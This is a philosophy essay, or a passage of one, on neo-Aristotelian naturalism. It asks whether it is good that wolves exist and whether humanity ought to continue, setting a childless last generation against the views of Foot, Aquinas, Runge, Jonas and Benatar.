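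Forrester calls Nozick's arguments silly and replies that staying alive takes effort, so anyone who does not choose to maintain his life has in effect chosen death. People have to be alive to pursue most of what they want, but this makes life a means, and they sometimes give it up for something they want more, as when a mother drowns while saving her child. O'Neil, in *Ayn Rand and the Is-Ought Problem*, objects that Rand gives no reason to choose life over death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, her ethics contains no duty to survive and covers only what people must do *if* they choose to live.

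Moen proposes a compromise in which life is the standard for deciding what to do and happiness is the purpose of doing it. This is more plausible, but it implies that being alive is valuable because of what a life can contain. Foot had already said something similar about basic goods.

If Rand's argument worked, it would show only that a wolf's life is good *for the wolf*. She thought nothing could be good in any other way. Moore believed that a beautiful world would be good even if nobody were there to enjoy it. Moen says this would strike Rand as like talking about libraries without books. Michael Huemer objects in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* that she assumes the very point that people like Moore dispute. Whether or not she is right about that point, her argument can't show that it is good that there are wolves.

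### Is it good that there are wolves?

In 1995 and 1996 the American government released 31 Canadian wolves in Yellowstone National Park, where people had killed off the last packs by the 1920s. Many biologists welcomed the wolves because they would keep down the number of elk. Many ranchers opposed the plan because they feared the wolves would kill their calves. Both sides agreed that a good wolf hunts, and the ranchers didn't want wolves there for that reason.

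"A good wolf hunts" means roughly that *if* something is a wolf, it is defective unless it hunts. This can be true even when there are no wolves. It is still true that a dodo with a withered leg was defective, but that doesn't tell us whether it would be good to have dodos again. McCarthy (2002), a theologian sympathetic to Foot, makes the same point about rats in *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature*. A rat in McCarthy's kitchen may have all the natural goodness a rat can have, but he still has good reason to think its presence there is not good.

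Geach's point about grammar explains why the inference fails. Jeffrey and Ward (2024), in *One goodness, many goodnesses, and the Divine Ideas Imitation Theory*, note that if Rodin was a better sculptor than Rembrandt, it doesn't follow that he was a better artist. Similarly, an excellent wolf need not be an excellent living thing, let alone something whose existence is excellent.

We need another premise to get from "a good wolf hunts" to "it is good that there are wolves". It might be that whatever is good for some creature is also good without qualification. Then, if living is good for wolves, it is good that they live. A utilitarian who counts the happiness of animals accepts something like this, but would have to subtract what the wolves' prey lose. And if Foot is right that being alive does not benefit a plant, the premise gives us no reason to want there to be oaks.

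Another possibility is that a species is good if it serves some larger whole. Marshner (1995) suggests that a spider's eating flies may be good because it serves a larger system that tends towards a balance between species. The biologists at Yellowstone could say the same of wolves. But we can then ask whether it is good that such a system exists, and we can't answer that the system serves itself. This view would also make anthrax good if it helped to keep grazing animals in check.

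Aquinas's premise that everything is good so far as it exists settles whether existing is good in itself. But it applies equally to wolves, calves and anthrax, so it would not have helped anyone at Yellowstone decide which to protect. Jeffrey and Ward therefore look for a theory that can also compare species. They complain that Foot's followers can explain in detail what makes a good bee but can't say that a human is better than a bee, and that Moore can say this but can't explain why.

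They can't explain it just by saying that better things are more like God. The philosopher Robert Adams held a view of this sort and thought it could explain even the goodness of a good dinner, since a psalm invites us to "taste and see" that God is good. Mark Murphy replied by imagining a disease that gives his flesh the taste and texture of chicken-fried steak. If tasting good made a thing more like God, the disease would improve him, which it plainly wouldn't.

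Jeffrey and Ward avoid this by appealing to species. They adopt a medieval theory in which God's idea of each possible kind of creature is an idea of one way to imitate God. A creature is good to the extent that it matches God's idea of its kind, and God's idea of a human does not include being tasty. Humans are better than bees if the idea of a human is the idea of a closer imitation of God.

The theory does not determine which ideas imitate God more closely, and Jeffrey and Ward say that it needs a good theology to do so. It also seems to leave part of the gap open, because an idea can be good even if it isn't good for anything to match it. God has ideas of *possible* creatures, so if dragons are possible, the idea of a dragon imitates God too, yet there are no dragons. Aquinas has a reason to want living examples, because he thinks no single creature could adequately represent God's goodness,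 so God made many kinds to supply what each lacks (I.47.1). Accepting this closes the gap, but relies on a belief about why God created anything.

McCarthy likewise thinks that Foot's account is incomplete without a doctrine of creation. Lee (2023), also drawing on Aquinas, argues that we can't make sense of moral duties and protections unless a virtuous human is good simply speaking, as well as good as a human. Foot tried to do without the idea of being good simply speaking. At the end of *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, she recommends getting used to the thought that there is "simply a blank" where others see the best state of affairs. But in *Life and Death*, in the London Review of Books, she counted the special moral significance of human life among the deep problems that philosophers had yet to solve.

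Foot could still say something about wolves by considering what a good human cares about. McCarthy observes that people find penguins wonderful regardless of what penguins do for them, and he thinks that someone who fails to see the good in cockroaches and spiders has a natural defect, which is rather harsh on people who dislike spiders. But a man who would let penguins die out to save himself the price of a stamp does seem to lack something, perhaps a capacity for wonder that most of us would be sorry to lose. So there may be good human reasons to want wolves and penguins to exist, even if Foot is right to give no answer on whether their existence is good in itself. The same argument works less well for humanity, because if there were no humans, nobody would lack the capacity for wonder.

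## A last generation without children, and whether humanity ought to continue

Suppose everyone freely decides to have no more children, and those who are babies at the time agree once they grow up. People go on keeping their promises and looking after one another, and they store enough food and medicine for the last survivors to grow old in comfort. About a century later, the last human dies.

If a whole generation chooses to have no children, its members have not killed, cheated or neglected anybody, but they have ended the species whose way of living was supposed to set the standard for judging them. An Aristotelian who sees nothing wrong with this seems to have no objection to human extinction as such, while one who objects has to explain what is wrong with a choice that has no victims.

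### One childless adult

Foot and Hursthouse judge plants and animals partly by how well they reproduce, so a childless adult might seem defective. But even among animals, not every healthy adult has offspring. Worker bees normally leave reproduction to the queen, and in most wolf packs only one pair breeds while the others help feed the pups.

Foot doesn't require childless people to help with other people's children, the way some childless wolves help with other wolves' pups. As Levy notes, Foot thinks the good of other animals is the same as self-maintenance and reproduction, but she denies this of humans. So she doesn't regard someone as defective for choosing other work over having children.

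Hursthouse includes the continuance of the species among her four ends, but she uses the ends to assess traits of character, and childlessness is not a trait. One man may have no children because he has devoted his life to his patients, another because he can't bear to spend money on anyone else. Her scheme gives us reason to criticise the second man's stinginess, which would be a fault even if he had children.

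### Everyone at once

Having other work to do seems a good excuse for not having children partly because other people are having them. Aquinas makes this point when he defends religious celibacy in the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II 152.2). He argues that each person has a duty to eat, because nobody can do it for him, but the duty to have children falls on humanity as a whole. It is enough if some people have children while others devote themselves to contemplation, just as some soldiers guard the camp while others carry the standards or fight.

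A population can stay steady even if many of its adults are celibate. If a fraction *c* of adults have no children, the rest need to average 2/(1 − *c*) each, ignoring deaths in childhood. With a fifth of adults childless, that is 2.5 children each. With nine-tenths childless it is 20, which is hardly possible. Any one person can therefore be excused from having children, as long as enough others have them.

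On Aquinas's view, then, the last generation has failed in a duty, though it is harder to say which of its members have. If every soldier carries a standard and nobody guards the camp, the army has gone wrong, although each man is doing something that armies need. Armies avoid this by having a commander assign the tasks. The last generation has instead agreed that nobody has to have children.

Anscombe's account of promising doesn't help to identify who is at fault if the last generation has no children. Someone who breaks a promise lets down the person he made it to, but the last generation has made no promise to people who will never exist. Aquinas can say that the last generation owes obedience to God, but Foot's account doesn't rely on God, so she needs another answer.

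### Runge's sustainability requirement

The German philosopher Richard Friedrich Runge (2024), in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism as a Metaethical Route to Virtue-Ethical Longtermism*, tries to find one in Foot's own theory. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders usually argue that the future could contain an enormous number of happy people. Runge rejects that reasoning and defends a more modest view, on which humanity ought to survive but need not be numerous or especially happy. His argument has five steps:

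1. A description of a life form covers a complete life cycle, which includes having offspring or helping others to have them.
2. So a description is invalid if a species that lived by it would die out.
3. Humans can affect whether later generations survive, and they know it.
4. So the survival of later generations is part of the description of how humans live now.
5. So a trait cannot be a human virtue if we know that it would lead to human extinction.

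Runge illustrates the second step with a false statement about mute swans, that a pair mates for life and raises a single chick. If this were true, the population would halve in each generation. A human population of eight billion that reproduced this way would fall to about two people after 32 generations, or roughly a thousand years. A description of how a species reproduces must also fit the dangers of its habitat. If one frog egg in a thousand survives, a pair that lays two eggs will almost certainly leave no offspring. The pair would need to lay about 2,000 eggs to replace itself.

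The third and fourth steps depend on humans being able to affect what happens after the next generation, which other animals can't do. The Stephens Island wren was a small flightless bird whose last refuge was an island off New Zealand, where cats arrived in the nineteenth century. Runge says there was nothing wrong with the wrens of the eighteenth century, although their descendants were doomed, because a wren can't affect events that far ahead. A thousand years ago, an asteroid that wiped out humanity would have been an accident, like the trap that catches the fastest deer. Runge thinks such an asteroid would now be more like the wolf that a healthy deer should notice and escape, because people can track asteroids and might deflect one. He makes an exception for dangers that nobody could ever avert, such as the final cooling of the universe.

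He also considers a case similar to that of the last generation, a society whose members agree to enjoy themselves at the cost of humanity's future. He doesn't think their agreement makes this acceptable. People can step back from their inclinations, but they remain human, and the standards for humans still apply to them.

### From a description to a duty

The second step of Runge's argument is plausible as a rule about descriptions, but a condition that a description must meet is not by itself an instruction to the creatures described. When Cornish was a living language, a grammar of it had to describe something that parents could pass on to their children. It did not follow that Cornish parents did wrong by raising their children to speak English. Some people regret the loss of the language, but nobody broke a rule of Cornish grammar by giving it up.

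Runge can reply that Foot's descriptions also serve as standards, so a three-legged bobcat is defective, not just atypical. But then we need to know which description of humans the childless fail to meet. It can't be "humans have children", since Foot allows a person to choose otherwise. More likely, it is "some humans have children and others do other work", which describes a way of living that could last indefinitely. Every member of the last generation fits the second half of that description.

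Runge might therefore do better to criticise the society than its members. He says that a society that does not respond to threats is like a beehive that produces no defenders. But the bees in such a hive would soon suffer for it, whereas the last generation lives in comfort.

In Runge's most persuasive example, Martians try to kill their grandchildren as soon as they learn that they have any, and usually succeed. A few Martians can't sense that they have become grandparents and have to be told. Runge argues that these few set the standard for the species, because only their way of living could continue, and that dishonesty about births might be a virtue among them. He adds that it makes no difference whether people kill their descendants or knowingly leave them no chance of survival. That seems right, but in both cases somebody dies who would otherwise have lived, whereas the last generation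 has no descendants to kill or abandon.

According to Runge, extinction would be bad because it would show that many people had been vicious, or had at least lived in dysfunctional societies. This explanation works when greed causes the extinction, because we can recognise greed whether or not it destroys us. But the last generation is considerate and fair, so the extinction is the only evidence of vice. Aristotle had the same difficulty with the Black Sea tribes.

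How an Aristotelian would judge the last generation depends on why they stopped having children. Suppose they learned that every future child would inherit a disease that causes constant pain. They would be acting from compassion, which normally helps humans raise their young. Compassion would still be a virtue if it led to this decision in such unusual circumstances, just as speed is still a good trait in a deer when it carries the deer into a trap first. If they simply found children a nuisance, an Aristotelian could say that they lacked a tenderness towards the young that humans need. But this would be a criticism of their characters, so it would apply even if their contraceptives had failed and the species had continued.

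An Aristotelian can also ask what the last generation loses. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people value depends on others living after them. It would be hard to care about planting an oak wood, training an apprentice or starting on a cure that will take sixty years if nobody would be there to benefit. If people need successors to live well, then a next generation is an Aristotelian necessity for the present one. This is a better argument than the one from descriptions, because it appeals to something the people making the choice need. But they would still have music, friendship and good food, and they might decide that these were enough. It also seems a little odd to create people mainly to give our own work a point.

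### Jonas's first duty

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) thought that people had a duty to ensure humanity's survival, whether or not the living gained from it. In his lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) pointed out that earlier moral philosophers had taken the existence of humans for granted and asked only how they should treat one another. Modern technology had made it possible for humans to end the species, so they had become responsible for its existence. He proposed a new imperative, one version of which is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth".

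Jonas saw that the imperative that humanity continue could not come from Kant's test, which asks whether everyone could consistently act on the same principle. The idea of humanity ending involves no contradiction. He did not base the imperative on happiness either, since he held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. He addressed it to public policy rather than private conduct, so it applies to a whole generation that chooses to have no children but not to a childless individual. He said that its ultimate grounding could "only be metaphysical", and admitted that he did not yet have the theory he needed.

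Hans Jonas tried to show why humanity ought to continue in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* explains that he starts from the fact that people act for purposes, and that these purposes affect what happens. Since humans evolved within nature, Jonas infers that purpose must exist more widely in nature, though not always with consciousness. It is clearest in living things, which die unless they keep replacing the matter they are made of. He concludes that a world with purposes is infinitely better than one without, and that this goodness gives anyone with the power to destroy purposeful beings a duty to protect them. His model for this duty is the care parents owe a newborn baby, whose helplessness is enough to oblige them to look after it.

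Jonas puts humans first because only they can take responsibility for anything. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020), in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*, quote his basic imperative, "that there be a mankind". It requires that humans exist and remain capable of responsibility, and it takes priority over duties to make future people happy. For Jonas, the last generation would violate the most basic duty, however kind its members were to one another.

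For Aristotle, living things have ends, and each does well by achieving the ends of its kind. Jonas adds a premise that Aristotle's ethics lacks, which is that it is good that beings with ends exist at all. Aristotle did say that being is better than not being, but he thought animal species had always existed and always would, so he had no reason to ask whether one of them ought to continue. Jonas's premise resembles Aquinas's claim about being and goodness, except that Jonas tries to support it with biology rather than a doctrine of creation.

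Like Rand's argument, Jonas's shows at most that a living thing's survival matters to that living thing, which is less than he needs. A newborn baby has needs that its parents can meet or ignore, but a child who hasn't been conceived has none. Young, in *Hans Jonas*, and Lopes both read Jonas as also claiming that nature as a whole tends towards conscious life or towards humanity. That would explain why humans matter so much, but few biologists would accept that evolution was directed towards producing us.

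Jonas also has to explain why the purposes of other living things, such as wolves and bees, would not be enough after the last human died. The French philosopher Paul Ricœur, whom Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux discuss, objected that a philosophy of biology shows only that life is concerned with its own continuation, and cannot explain why what is distinctively human should survive. Jonas answers that without humans there would be no responsibility in the world. But a duty may bind people only while they exist. People ought to keep their promises, for example, but it does not follow that they ought to make promises so that there will be some to keep. And if responsibility is what matters, another species could supply it. Yudkowsky's Babyeaters take their duties very seriously, so humanity might be replaceable by beings whose idea of duty horrifies us.

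### Benatar's asymmetry

The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks the last generation would be doing the right thing. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm to the person who does so. He compares a world in which someone exists with one in which that person never does:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
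| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

The two cells on the right differ because Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, never existing is better as far as pain is concerned and no worse as far as pleasure is concerned, since a person who never exists does not miss anything. This holds whatever the amounts of pleasure and pain. David Boonin, one of Benatar's critics, imagines a child whose life contains a million units of pleasure and a hundred of pain. Benatar's *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012) maintains that even this child is not better off existing.

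Benatar argues for the asymmetry by pointing to four common judgments it would explain. Most philosophers who have written about future people think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. It is odd to have a child for that child's own sake, but not odd to decide against having one because the child would suffer. People can regret having a child for the sake of that child, if it suffers, but they can't regret not having a child for the sake of one who never existed. We are sad about people who suffer in distant places, but not about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

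Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts all four cells but denies that Benatar's conclusion follows. On Draper's view, a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. If she does exist, her pleasures count, and a very happy life is better for her than no life. If she never exists, they do not count, and never existing is better. Since the standard depends on which outcome occurs, neither outcome is better overall. This avoids that conclusion, but it also means that creating a happy child does not benefit the child.

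### A good life is not a sum

An Aristotelian will probably object first to the table's two rows. Foot had already rejected the view that life is a benefit because its goods outweigh its evils. Pain can also be part of living well. Someone who felt no grief when a friend died would suffer less, but the friendship would be missing something.

*Hooray for babies* (Spurrett 2011) proposed adding a row to Benatar's table for goods other than pleasure, such as the value of an individual human life. Benatar replied that pleasure and pain are only examples, and that the rows cover benefits and harms of every kind. On his view, nobody on the uninhabited island is deprived of friendship or wisdom, just as nobody there is deprived of pleasure. So saying that the human good includes more than pleasure is not enough to answer him.

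An essay from Philosophy Press argues that humans do badly even by the standard of these richer goods, since we know only a tiny fraction of what there is to know. Aristotelians have a good reply, which is that humans should be judged by the standard for their own kind, and a human isn't defective for not knowing everything.

The Aristotelian can also challenge Benatar's claim that absent pain is good. If "good for a human" means contributing to someone's living well as a human, then nothing is good or bad for a person who never exists, including the absence of toothaches or friendships. Benatar says that the absence of pain is better when judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But judged by those same interests, the absence of friendship seems worse, so he needs his four examples to justify treating the two differently. The examples give him some support,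 especially the one about our duties, though people may reject a duty to create happy children for other reasons, such as the burden on parents.

So an Aristotelian can deny that being born is always a harm, but this gives the last generation no reason to have children. Benatar accepts that pleasure is good for the beings who exist, but not that it is good for there to be beings who feel it. To make the second claim look absurd, he imagines creatures called shmersons, who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears, and asks whether it is worse that there are none. Foot's followers can agree with Benatar here, but Jonas disagrees because he thinks it is better that beings with purposes exist.

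The Aristotelian also has to consider the children who would have bad lives by human standards. If one life in a hundred lacks the basic goods on Foot's list, a new generation of eight billion will include 80 million people whose lives are no benefit to them, and some of them will suffer terribly. By having no children, the last generation prevents these bad lives, and no unborn person loses anything. Foot does not think that goodness adds up across different people, so an Aristotelian who follows her cannot reply that the good lives of the other 7.92 billion outweigh the bad ones.
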